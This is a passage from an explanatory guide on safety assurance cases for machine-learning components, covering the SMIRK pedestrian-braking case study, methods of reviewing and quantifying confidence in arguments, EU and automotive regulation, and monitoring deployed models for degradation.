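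The likely cause is that the worker looks different from the three figures in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the general problem that an input can lie inside the operational design domain but be unfamiliar to the model, because the training data for that part of the domain were insufficient. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which uses a similar simulated braking system as its example, lists clothing among the variations that can make such a system fail its safety requirements.

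These rejections are more serious because of a design rule that SMIRK's developers call "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". Ordinarily, missing a person in one image delays detection by a tenth of a second, because SMIRK can detect them in the next one. But after the anomaly detector rejects an object, SMIRK keeps ignoring it whatever later images show, so a worker rejected when the radar raises the alarm stays ignored. The danger is smaller above 45 km/h. At those speeds, the car is still more than 50 metres from a person standing in the road when it comes within four seconds of them, and the anomaly detector added no misses at that range.

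SMIRK fails a second requirement more plainly. The requirement allows SMIRK to miss the pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the developers checked the results against a limit of 3%. The verification result was 2.3%, which passes their check but fails the requirement as written. The detector alone would have met the requirement easily, at 0.13%, but it allows too many false positives, so neither version of the component meets every requirement in the specification.

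SMIRK also has trouble with pedestrians who are partly outside the picture. With both networks, it missed them in 226 of 1,031 verification images, or 22%. Borg and colleagues expected this and recorded it in the log of erroneous behaviour. Many of these people are just entering or leaving the camera's view, so neighbouring images may show them whole, but if someone steps out close to the car, there may not be time for another image.

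### Tests of the whole system

The developers also ran complete encounters in the simulator. For pedestrians, they varied the starting point, distance, figure, walking speed, walking direction and speed of the car. They used pairwise coverage to reduce the 2,430 possible combinations of the chosen values to 25 scenarios. They reduced the 324 combinations for the shapes to 13. They then ran all 38 scenarios again after randomly changing the numerical values by up to 10%.

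SMIRK started braking at the first possible image in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a shape. The repeat runs also passed. The slowest analysis of an image took 51.6 milliseconds, within the 100 available. The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios, both of which began at short range. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second when it hit them.

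These collisions do not count as failures, because the safety requirement is to start braking, not to avoid every impact. In the second collision, the car had about a second to brake, and at the average deceleration of the first it should have slowed to about 12 metres per second. Borg and colleagues report that it barely slowed but do not explain why.

The 25 scenarios also cannot achieve the complete pairwise coverage the developers intended. Six figures and five walking directions form 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one, so at least 30 scenarios are needed. The published list covers 21 pairs. All nine missing pairs involve someone walking straight towards the car or straight away from it. The developers may have excluded some combinations because they would not lead to a collision, but any of the six figures could start in the middle of the road and walk towards the car. Only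 the woman in business clothes does this in the published list, and the car barely slowed in that scenario.

The 13 scenarios with shapes have a similar gap. The plan includes stationary objects and objects that start on the road, but in every published scenario the shape moves in from the side. None of them tests a box lying in the road, one of the more ordinary things that might cause ghost braking.

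The construction worker appears in four of the pedestrian scenarios, and SMIRK braked for him each time. If it rejected him in 8.5% of encounters, it would still pass all four tests about 70% of the time, so these passes are weak evidence that it detects him reliably.

### How much the evidence can support

The number of images makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because each pedestrian scenario supplies about 112 images, and images from the same scenario are not independent. If results within a scenario had a correlation of only 0.1, the 139,526 internal test images would provide as much evidence as fewer than 12,000 independent ones.

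Even that number is far too optimistic for a claim about people in general. The internal test, which contains two pedestrian figures, gave a miss rate of 0.31% within 50 metres. The verification data, which contains three other figures, gave a rate ten times higher, and almost the whole increase came from one man. More scenarios with the first two figures could not have revealed this, and nobody knows how well SMIRK would detect a ninth figure. The average of 3.2% is also specific to a population in which one pedestrian in three is a construction worker. It would probably be lower on most roads and could be higher beside roadworks.

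Borg and colleagues do not discuss these limits on the sample, apart from noting that the simulator offers little diversity, but they acknowledge several others. They point out that a false positive in the image tests is often not an error in the car. If the detector draws a box around half of a pedestrian, the overlap may be below 0.5, although braking would be right. After the anomaly detector removed the shapes, most of the remaining false positives in verification were distant children with poorly fitting boxes. New members of the project found this confusing, and the developers recommend training staff in what the measures mean. They reserve the term "ghost braking" for mistakes by the whole system.

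They also warn that a simulator provides poor examples of non-pedestrians. Nothing appears on a simulated road unless somebody scripts it, and only the movement of the clouds varies naturally in these scenes. The detector could not tell pedestrians from simple shapes until the developers added images of cylinders to the training data. A camera on a real road would also record signposts, animals, litter and shadows. The evidence against ghost braking comes from a handful of smooth shapes, so it would be rash to extend it to a deer or a scarecrow.

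The radar evidence is also weak because every human figure has the same radar signature and every shape has a simple spherical one. Borg and colleagues accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results.

The developers needed several attempts to get the anomaly detector to work. When they gave it the whole image, the background hid the differences between pedestrians and shapes. It worked best on the contents of the pedestrian detector's box, stretched to a standard shape. Even then it was unreliable at close range, so SMIRK does not use it for objects less than ten metres away. The defence against ghost braking is therefore missing at the distances where a driver behind has the least warning.

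Choosing between versions of the detector also required judgement. YOLOv5's default formula gives 90% of the weight to an average over strict and lenient overlap thresholds. The developers used only the lenient threshold of 0.5, because a simpler measure is easier to explain in a safety case. They note that a formula could also reward fairness between groups of pedestrians. Such a formula, applied to the complete component on data with more varied clothing, might have exposed the problem with the worker during development.

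Borg and colleagues' last caveat is that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what, because the industrial partners feared legal liability. They accept that this weakens the research. It also weakens the safety case, which relies in part on the verification team having been independent of the developers. An outsider now has to take much of that independence on trust.

The argument for deployment also does not adequately address missed pedestrians. It relies on the anomaly detector and the hand-written rules both to monitor for wrong inputs and outputs and to ensure an acceptable response. In response, SMIRK refrains from braking and leaves control to the driver. This addresses ghost braking, but SMIRK has no component that would notice a pedestrian the pedestrian detector had overlooked. The only remaining protection is an attentive driver, and the safety case contains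 no evidence about drivers.

### What later work has done with SMIRK

Researchers have mainly treated SMIRK as a precedent. Yu and colleagues do so, but argue that existing safety cases do not suit cars that take instructions. SMIRK does not take instructions, so this limits the reuse of its argument but is not a fault in it.

The trade-off between false alarms and misses has received more attention. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024), Henriksson and Berger examine a different way of rejecting unfamiliar inputs, using networks that assign every pixel of a street scene to a class. They trained three networks on one set of driving images and tested them on four. Rejecting doubtful pixels greatly reduced the risk of wrong classifications, but the networks classified fewer pixels. The drawback that SMIRK's anomaly detector showed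 in a simulator therefore also appears with other detectors and data.

RISE coordinates a successor project, SMILE IV, which adapts the safety architecture to two kinds of small autonomous vehicle working in different environments. Volvo Group is one of the partners. These vehicles would test the approach on objects that were not scripted in advance.

### The case as linked records

The published tables contain the construction worker's results, but finding them takes several subtractions across different pages. The records below restate this part of the case in the form of a conceptual model. The wording of the claims and the estimates for individual figures are not from the published case.

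| Record | Content | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement R | Miss rate of at most 7% within 50 m | Data requirement D |
| Data requirement D | Images of every pedestrian type in the conditions of use | Slices "women", "children" and "men" |
| Slice "women" | Verification images within 50 m; one figure, in business clothes | Result 1 |
| Slice "children" | Verification images within 50 m; one figure | Result 2 |
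| Slice "men" | Verification images within 50 m; one figure, a construction worker | Result 3 |
| Result 1 | At most 0.3%, both networks, estimated | Claim B |
| Result 2 | 0.81%, both networks, published | Claim B |
| Result 3 | About 8.5%, both networks, estimated | Claim B |
| Result 4 | 3.2%, both networks, all figures, published | Claim A |
| Claim A | The average miss rate meets requirement R | Result 4 |
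| Claim B | The miss rate meets requirement R for every pedestrian type | Results 1, 2 and 3 |

Claims A and B are easy to confuse in ordinary prose, where "the requirement is satisfied" could mean either. When they are recorded separately, each needs its own evidence. Before anyone estimated results 1 and 3, a query for slices without a result would have returned "women" and "men", because the published results for those slices combine all distances. Somebody would then have had to calculate the two missing rates, and the second would have contradicted claim B.

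Recording the number of figures in each slice is just as useful. The slice for men has 69,292 images, which sounds like plenty of evidence about men, but they all show the same figure. The figure count gives readers a reason to check who he is. The slice with the same name in the internal test contains a different man, in business-casual clothes, and the anomaly detector added only ten misses on it.

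Each result is also recorded with the version of the component that produced it. The detector alone missed 0.18% within 50 metres, but SMIRK combines it with an anomaly detector, so this figure does not apply to the complete system. When the developers added the anomaly detector, a query could have listed every claim that still relied on the earlier results.

Storing each number once would have prevented some smaller errors. The limit on sequences with repeated misses is 1% in the specification but 3% in the test report. One table gives 2,972 misses within 50 metres where two others give 2,927, and only 2,927 fits the rest of the arithmetic. The slice for partly visible pedestrians cites the data requirement on camera angles, although a different requirement covers partial views.

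The developers could add the construction worker to the training data, and the anomaly detector would probably stop rejecting him. But they could then no longer use him as a fair test, and the simulator's catalogue contains no other construction worker, so the slice "men" would need a new male figure before anyone could support claim B.

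## Judging whether the argument is good enough

SMIRK's safety case passed its developers' own checks, although the component seems to have missed one type of pedestrian in about 8.5% of the images showing that type. A reviewer has to find such faults in an argument that somebody else wrote and believes. The size of many cases makes this harder. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages with nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers who first have to work out the argument from the documents may comment on its presentation without getting to its content.

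### An order of review

The GSN standard uses a four-stage review devised by the safety engineer Tim Kelly. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks that the diagram is well formed, checks that it contains enough detail to judge, and only then criticises the reasoning. The criticism itself can follow four questions:

1. Is the top claim the right one?
2. Does each step follow?
3. Does the evidence match its description?
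4. What would defeat the claim?

The order saves work, because there is little point in auditing a test report that supports the wrong claim. Suppose a supplier offers the factory a new classifier with this argument.

| Claim | Support offered |
|---|---|
| A. The classifier is good enough to replace the inspectors | Claims B, C and D |
| B. It is more accurate than the inspectors, at 98% against 96% | A test on 1,000 photographs from ordinary production; last year's audit of the inspectors |
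| C. It finds cracks when the inspection lamp is old | Its answers stayed the same on 300 photographs darkened by software |
| D. It has proved itself in use | A three-month trial without a customer complaint |

The top claim, A, is too vague because it sets no limits for "good enough". For each finish, the factory needs a classifier that misses at most 5% of cracks and scraps at most 2% of sound parts. Once the reviewer writes these limits into claim A, they can see that none of the claims below it gives a rate of missed cracks.

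Claim B depends on the unstated premise that the two accuracy figures describe similar parts. The premise is false because the audit covered only parts that the inspectors had set aside as doubtful. If a tenth of all parts are doubtful and the inspectors sort 99.5% of the others correctly, their overall accuracy is 0.1 × 96% + 0.9 × 99.5%, or about 99.2%, which is higher than the classifier's.

The evidence for claim C does not match its description. The reviewer opens the files and finds that all 300 photographs show sound parts, so the test could not have revealed a missed crack.

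Claim D fails when the reviewer looks for another explanation of the same facts. During the trial, inspectors rechecked every part the classifier passed, so a classifier that missed half the cracks would probably have produced no complaints either.

These faults in the argument don't show that the classifier is bad. The reviewer should say how to fix each one. For the missed cracks, the fix is to test the classifier on new cracked parts. If the test included 500 cracked parts of each finish, the factory could accept up to 16 misses.

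### Three places to look for doubt

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) gives reviewers a more systematic way to search. It starts from what developers would like to prove, which is that the model meets its safety guarantees on at least an agreed share of the inputs that satisfy the assumptions about use, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. Nobody can measure this share directly, so developers measure substitutes, such as detection rates, on a finite sample. "Assurance uncertainty" includes not knowing how far the measured failure rate is from the real one.

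To find its sources, Burton and Herd use a scheme that Hawkins and others proposed in 2011. It marks each undefended assertion in an argument, whether about the context, the evidence or the inference from one claim to another. The table gives examples from Burton's talk *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023).

| Assertion | Question about a pedestrian detector | Possible remedy |
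|---|---|---|
| Context | Do people agree on what a pedestrian is, and on where one might appear? | Require the detector to find every obstacle, human or not; narrow the conditions of use |
| Evidence | Do the test results represent performance on the road? | Analyse the results statistically; add different kinds of test |
| Inference | Does the argument cover every cause of failure? | Carry out a safety analysis, backed by targeted experiments |

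The remedies also have drawbacks. A car that must react to every obstacle may brake for a plastic bag, which brings back the hazard of ghost braking.

Burton and Herd also grade how deep a doubt goes, using four levels from the economist Sheila Dow. For the factory's test on 500 cracked parts, the levels would be roughly as follows:

- Chance: will the classifier catch the crack in the next part?
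- Precision: how wide is the interval around the measured miss rate?
- Validity: are the 500 parts like the ones the line will produce?
- Structure: do the engineers know what kinds of crack exist at all?

At each level, people can still make a precise judgement if the uncertainty is mild, but only a partial one if it is severe. If they are ignorant, they cannot judge at all. An argument deserves high confidence if the uncertainty is no more than mild at all four levels. Burton and Herd think the gap between measured and real failure rates is most sensitive to doubts about validity and structure, which more photographs from the same source would not reduce.

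The precision of a reported score also deserves a check. In experiments for *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) found that single figures for common measures tended to overstate performance, and they recommend giving probable bounds. Burton expects some gap between estimated and actual risk to remain in any non-trivial system, so developers have to compensate with more conservative methods or with protection elsewhere in the system. Burton also lists as an open question what target values common machine-learning measures should have, which a reviewer faces at the top of the argument.

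### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have proposed a stricter standard for the whole argument, called Assurance 2.0, in which belief in the top claim should be "indefeasible". *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that people may still have doubts, but they must have examined every credible objection thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining objection would change the decision.

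The method distinguishes deductive steps, in which the parent claim must be true whenever the claims below it are true, from inductive steps, in which the lower claims only make the parent likely. Steps between claims should be deductive, so that uncertainty about the world enters at the bottom of the argument, where evidence supports a claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which first set out the method, allows inductive steps only if they are absolutely necessary. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if the lower claims merely suggest the parent, either the step is a fallacy or a claim is missing.

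For example, the factory might argue that the classifier meets its limits on matte parts and on polished parts, and therefore on all parts. This follows only if every part is matte or polished. In Assurance 2.0, the author writes that condition down as a side-claim, so a reviewer who has seen painted parts on the line knows which claim to challenge.

An assurance argument uses evidence in two steps. The first supports a claim about what was measured, such as "The classifier missed 14 of 500 cracked parts." The second connects that claim to a useful one, such as "It will miss at most 5% of cracks on this line." Bloomfield and Rushby use a story from the Second World War to show the danger of merging these steps. Returning American bombers had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. This seemed to show that the fuselage needed armour, but the figures came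 only from aircraft that had survived. Aircraft hit in the engines were less likely to return, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where there were no holes.

To judge how much a piece of evidence *E* adds to a claim *C*, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several measures. One compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

weight of evidence = log [P(*E* | *C*) ÷ P(*E* | not *C*)]

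In the supplier's trial, a clean record was almost as likely with a bad classifier as with a good one, so the ratio is close to 1 and the weight is close to zero. Another measure compares belief in the claim before and after seeing the evidence. If an expert's confidence rises from 50% to 90%, the value is log₁₀(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm". On these measures, a different kind of evidence usually adds more than a second successful test, because a second success is expected after the first.

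#### Defeaters and residual doubts

Developers and reviewers then search for defeaters and attach each one to the part of the argument it challenges. The defeater's state determines how the challenged claim counts in the assessment.

| State of the defeater | Status of the challenged claim | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet resolved | Unsupported | Somebody investigates |
| Sustained: the objection is right | Unsupported | The team changes the argument or the system, or accepts the flaw as a residual doubt |
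| Refuted: the objection is wrong | As if the defeater were absent | The team keeps the record for later reviewers |

A sustained defeater normally leaves the claim unsupported but does not make it false. For example, near-duplicates in the factory's test set would remove the support for the claimed accuracy, though the classifier might still achieve it. A defeater can make a claim false only if it is the claim's exact negation.

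When the team cannot remove a doubt, it may accept it as a residual doubt if people judge it insignificant. A reviewer needs to see the reasons for that judgment. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reason for raising each defeater, the assumptions behind it and its possible impact, and considers this record especially important when someone dismisses a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes doubts about logic, about evidence and about the world outside the developer's control, and suggests monitoring after deployment for the last kind.

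Reviewers should also consider residual doubts in combination. If a case contains 20 independent doubts, each with a 1% chance of overturning the decision, the chance that at least one does is about 18%.

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their account mainly for conventional systems, which their developers understand almost completely. Nobody understands a large neural network that well. Applying the method to a learned component moves much of the doubt into side-claims and evidence steps, such as "The test photographs represent the parts on the line." This doesn't reduce the doubt, but it makes it easier for a reviewer to find.

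### Putting a number on confidence

A manager who has to approve a system may want one figure for the strength of the argument. The simplest methods start with people's confidence in the lowest claims and combine it upwards. Suppose the factory's engineers are 95% confident that the classifier meets its limits on matte parts, 90% confident for polished parts, and 95% confident that no other finish occurs. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two ways to combine these:

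product: 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 81%

sum of doubts: 100% − (5% + 10% + 5%) = 80%

Multiplying the confidence figures for the claims assumes that each figure already takes the truth of the other claims into account. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a worst case without that assumption. Both results fall quickly as an argument grows. With 20 supporting claims at 95% each, the first is 36% and the second is zero, though every claim is well supported. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore attach little meaning to the absolute values, and use them to compare arguments or to see where more evidence would help most.

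Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway have made the best-known criticism of such methods. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals, five of them based on Bayesian networks, five on other theories of evidence and two on different methods. They altered the proposers' examples and found that every method could give implausible results.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a simple counterexample to their own product method. If the engineers delete the claim about polished parts, confidence in the top claim rises from 81% to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, even though the engineers now know less.

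Bloomfield and Rushby reply that such methods try to measure confidence and check soundness at the same time, whereas in Assurance 2.0 people check soundness first. Without the claim about polished parts, the conclusion about all parts no longer follows, so a reviewer would reject the argument before anyone calculated confidence in it. This answers the deletion example well, but it does not show that the confidence figure for a sound argument is accurate, and in 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet tried their tools on Graydon and Holloway's examples. In August 2025 they stopped recommending either calculation for general use. Their replacement, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), takes account of how far the lower claims depend on one another and how they remove particular concerns about the parent claim.

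Counting defeaters avoids the need to estimate probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score, called a Baconian probability, that gives the number of resolved defeaters and the total. But a team that has resolved three out of four can invent 16 trivial objections, resolve them all and report 19 out of 20, even though the unresolved defeater may be the only one that matters. *Defeater Cards* calls such trivial objections "confidence-inflating" defeaters and warns about them.

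A confidence figure also means little without an idea of what happens if the judgement is wrong. In slides for a 2024 panel, Bloomfield (2024) gives a formula for this:

expected failure rate = confidence × target + (1 − confidence) × worst rate if the judgement is wrong

Suppose the factory is 90% confident that the classifier misses at most 5% of cracks, but the classifier could miss up to 30% if that judgement is wrong. The expected miss rate is then at most 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. With 1,000 cracked parts a month, up to 75 would be expected to reach the customer, above the limit of 50. Evidence that rules out a 30% miss rate may be more useful than raising the confidence from 90% to 93%.

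A figure such as 90% also does not show how people arrived at it. One engineer may base it on 500 tests and another on a hunch, but it affects the total in the same way. Using these numbers to find weak branches is reasonable, but a reviewer should not accept a case just because its total exceeds some threshold.

### The case against assurance cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has raised a more basic objection to assurance cases. She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, so analysts should instead look for ways the system could cause harm.

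The usual example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

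The Nimrod example shows that an organisation can produce a safety case without examining the hazards. It cannot show whether safety cases make people more or less careful on average. That would need a comparison with other methods, and little such evidence exists. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, find a consensus among safety researchers in favour of safety cases for AI, but accept an earlier verdict that the "empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak". They point out that this is true of many engineering methods, because convincing experiments are laborious and expensive. The M3S experiment had only 13 participants and tested a whole modelling tool, of which the safety argument was one part.

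The search for defeaters is a response to Leveson's objection. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to raise doubts deliberately to guard against confirmation bias, although they accept that the best way to do this still needs evaluation. It would be sensible to give the search to people who gain nothing from the system's approval. A reviewer can also ask what the team changed because of the assurance case. If months of work on the argument led to no new tests, narrower claims or design changes, that work may well have produced only paperwork.

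### Language models as authors and reviewers

Language models can draft an assurance case in minutes, which makes it easier both to find faults and to produce convincing paperwork. In an early trial, *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) compared safety cases written by GPT-4 with three published ones. The drafts were similar in meaning to the originals but only moderately accurate.

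Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four assurance cases. They used three styles of prompt and a separate review for each of Kelly's four stages, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 960 reviews. The models' average ratings looked similar, but the models hardly agreed on particular cases. Their agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

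In an argument about a pump that delivers painkillers, the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" had no support. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both found this gap, but Gemini also wrongly reported that the claim about underinfusion had no support. Both claims had the label G3, which seems to have caused this error.

A human assessor graded how useful the reviews were, with 1 as the best score. When the prompts included step-by-step instructions, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.6 to 1.9 for checking the form of the diagram and 2.7 to 3.0 for attacking the argument. Some of the models' objections concerned documents that the cases cited but the researchers could not supply. A reviewer with those documents would have dismissed these objections.

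These models are now far behind the best ones, and their scores are a poor guide to what a current model can do. A team that wants to use a current model should test it on assurance cases like its own. The team can plant known faults, such as a test report for the wrong version, and count how many the model finds and how many it reports that aren't there. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) proposes training a classifier on experts' judgements to grade the defeaters that a language model writes. A model should not be the only reviewer of a case it drafted, since it may repeat the same mistake.

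### Who judges in practice

Usually the developer prepares and reviews the case, and an outside authority then decides whether to accept it. What the authority asks to see depends on the product.

For road vehicles, the main document on AI is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. According to Wolny and colleagues, it treats the safety case as a key deliverable. The safety case should contain a claim that the AI system poses no unreasonable risk, the safety-related properties that support the claim, and evidence for each property. An annex provides an outline for the argument. The completed safety case can form part of a case for the whole vehicle, which an assessor can examine using UL 4600. This American standard for autonomous products focuses on whether a safety case is reasonably complete and well formed.

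The EU AI Act works differently. It has no general requirement for an assurance case, but it imposes duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. An AI system falls into this class if it is a safety component of a product and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. The Act also lists other high-risk uses, such as recruitment. Two of the duties bear directly on test results:

- Data: the training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose.
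- Accuracy: the system must be appropriately accurate and robust, and its instructions must state the accuracy levels and the measures used.

The Act does not define an appropriate level of accuracy, so the provider still has to derive and defend a threshold. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). These duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

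Where an outside assessment is necessary, a notified body carries it out. This is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the task. According to *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026), the Act has the notified body examine the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation, including the records of risk management and data governance. It can also ask for access to the data sets and the model, for further evidence, and in some cases for retraining.

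Locherer and colleagues think an assurance argument would help a notified body navigate this material and test claims and evidence one at a time. But notified bodies have not yet settled on a systematic method for judging AI safety components, and there may be too few of them with the right expertise. Wolny and colleagues raise the deeper problem that neither the AI Act nor the EU's Machinery Regulation explains why a product that meets all the listed requirements would be safe. They also warn that following the standards' guidance on safety cases hardly guarantees that a notified body will accept the argument. A developer would do well to agree the top claim and the form of the argument with the assessor before collecting the test data.

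## Keeping the argument valid after deployment

An assessor approves one version of the factory's classifier, for the parts and lighting that the argument describes, based on the evidence available at the time. A year later the argument may be wrong, even if it had no mistakes when it was approved.

### Why sound arguments expire

A component's inputs can change even when the component does not. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical prediction systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models or their thresholds. One system ranks hospital patients by their risk of needing intensive care within a day. Its ranking score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.82 in validation to 0.78 after the first six months. Across the four systems, deterioration was associated much more strongly with missing and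 late inputs, such as laboratory values that had not yet arrived, than with changes in patient demographics.

Retraining produces a component that the old tests did not cover. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends reassessing the performance claim after retraining, a change to a threshold, or a change to how inputs reach the model. Wider use can invalidate an argument even if the software stays the same. If the factory installs the same classifier on a line with a faster belt, the photographs may be blurred in a way that nobody tested.

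People can also discover a new weakness after deployment. In 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis passed stopped school buses, and the company recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covers versions from August 20 until just before the release of November 5. All the vehicles had the update by November 17, according to TTNews's *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. But the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists incidents on January 12 and 14, 2026 among those it is investigating, and installing an update does not show that it worked. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its vehicles have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that average cannot support a claim about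 school buses.

### Continuous argument engineering

In *Continuous Argument Engineering*, Ishikawa and Matsuno (2018) accept the uncertainty about untested inputs as permanent and propose that teams keep analysing, managing and updating the argument.

Their approach affects how an argument splits a claim. Engineers can argue that a conventional brake controller is safe by arguing separately about each specified function, and this split remains valid until somebody changes the design. For a learned component, it is often more useful to argue separately about each known weakness. In an example on a 2019 poster by Ishikawa and colleagues, the claim is that an image recogniser is reliable in its weak areas, and one goal beneath it covers foggy images. But the list of weak areas depends on the current model and environment. Retraining may fix the weakness in fog and create one in low sun, which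 may be as unexpected as the weakness found by the test by hue.

The poster's "continuous decomposition" pattern marks such a split as provisional. It adds a goal stating that the team continuously assesses whether the split is still valid. Evidence for this goal includes experiments and analyses of operational data. Suppose the operational data include many recognition errors in images with low sun. The added goal and the claim above it then lose their support, even though the recogniser still passes every fog test.

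"Continuously assesses" is too vague to check, so a team has to replace it with a specific commitment, such as labeling 500 random images each month and reopening the split if any attribute outside the list has an error rate above 10%. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) similarly marks the parts of an argument that still need evidence or depend on a monitor. After a change, engineers start with those parts, rank them by safety importance and the effort needed to get new evidence, and record whether each needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review.

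### Finding the claims that a change affects

*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) presents a five-step method that automates part of this work. Its example is a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera for emergency braking. The vehicle's safety argument may fail when the vehicle moves to another shop floor.

1. Record a baseline, consisting of the deployed system, its safety case in GSN and the documents behind each item of evidence.
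2. Look for changes in incident reports, regulations, the factory's layout and the vehicle's own monitors.
3. Turn each assumption and item of evidence into a metric or a logical formula, so that software can check whether it still holds.
4. Attach tags such as "braking distance" to each one, so that a query can find everything related to a change.
5. Update the argument. If all the evidence still holds, engineers only change the stored values. If some fails, they try to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. If the change introduces new kinds of error, people may have to restructure the argument.

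One claim in the example is that false alarms affect only the vehicle's performance and not its safety. The formula behind it can be put in words:

if the gap to the vehicle behind is at least that vehicle's braking distance, then a false alarm does not cause a collision

Suppose vehicles keep 3 metres apart, and the one behind travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. Its braking distance is 2 metres. The factory then raises the speed limit to 3 metres per second, which increases the braking distance to 4.5 metres. A query for "braking distance" finds the formula, but the formula is still true because it covers only gaps that are long enough. The team therefore needs a separate check that the gap is at least the braking distance. That check now fails, so false alarms have become a safety problem.

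Cheng and colleagues built a research prototype that displays the argument as a tree, keeps the evidence in a database and takes metrics from a testing tool for neural networks. In their published example, the tool highlights one invalid item in red. They do not report how many affected claims it finds or misses after a real change. Missing tags would hide some claims, so a team should also follow the recorded links between data, tests and claims. Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating some tests even when all the evidence appears valid, in case the argument has gaps.

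### What monitoring can show

| Signal | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift | New inputs differ from the test data | A change in the right answers |
| Estimated uncertainty for each prediction | The component is unsure about this input | Confident mistakes, and estimates that have become wrong |
| Incidents | A failure has occurred in use | Failures that nobody notices or reports |
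| Delayed correct answers | The real error rate, by slice | Anything that has changed since |

Suppose the factory's customer starts to count hairline marks as cracks. The photographs and the classifier's outputs stay the same, but more of the outputs are now wrong. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated this kind of change by altering only the correct answers, and every measure that works without those answers did not change. Conversely, inputs can change greatly without doing any harm.

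Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (November 2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, measured how well drift signals predict a real loss of accuracy. Their model estimates how radio signals change on the way to a base station. Transmissions contain pilots, signals the receiver already knows. One monitor estimates the model's error directly by hiding some pilots from it and comparing the model's estimates with what the receiver measured at those pilots. In simulations, the team set each monitor to a 5% false alarm rate under reference conditions, then tested it under many others.

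| Monitor | Alarms when error rose by at least half | Alarms when error rose by at most a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in the inputs | 38% | 31% |
| Drift in the network's internal activity | 58% | 34% |
| Direct estimate of error | 82% | 9% |

Input drift barely distinguished harmful changes from harmless ones. Few other components have an equivalent of pilots, but the factory could run 20 parts with known cracks past the camera on each shift. This would reveal a dim lamp or a dirty lens but not a problem with a new type of steel. The monitored error also has to be the one that matters. In one test, Darabi and colleagues used their direct estimate to choose between the model and a conventional method. The average error fell, but the receiver failed to decode 33% to 39% of data blocks, compared with 16% to 17% when it used only the conventional method.

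*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for classifiers. It generates slightly different versions of the model's last layer, counts how often their answers differ from the model's, and raises an alarm if the disagreement is unusually high. One test used batches of 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, the harder test set that Recht and colleagues built. The new monitor detected the problem in 74% of trials, an older disagreement method in 83%, and five tests for a changed distribution in only 4% to 12%. But on heart disease data, one of those five tests detected 98% of the harmful changes and the new monitor 69%, so a team should try several monitors on past changes in its own data.

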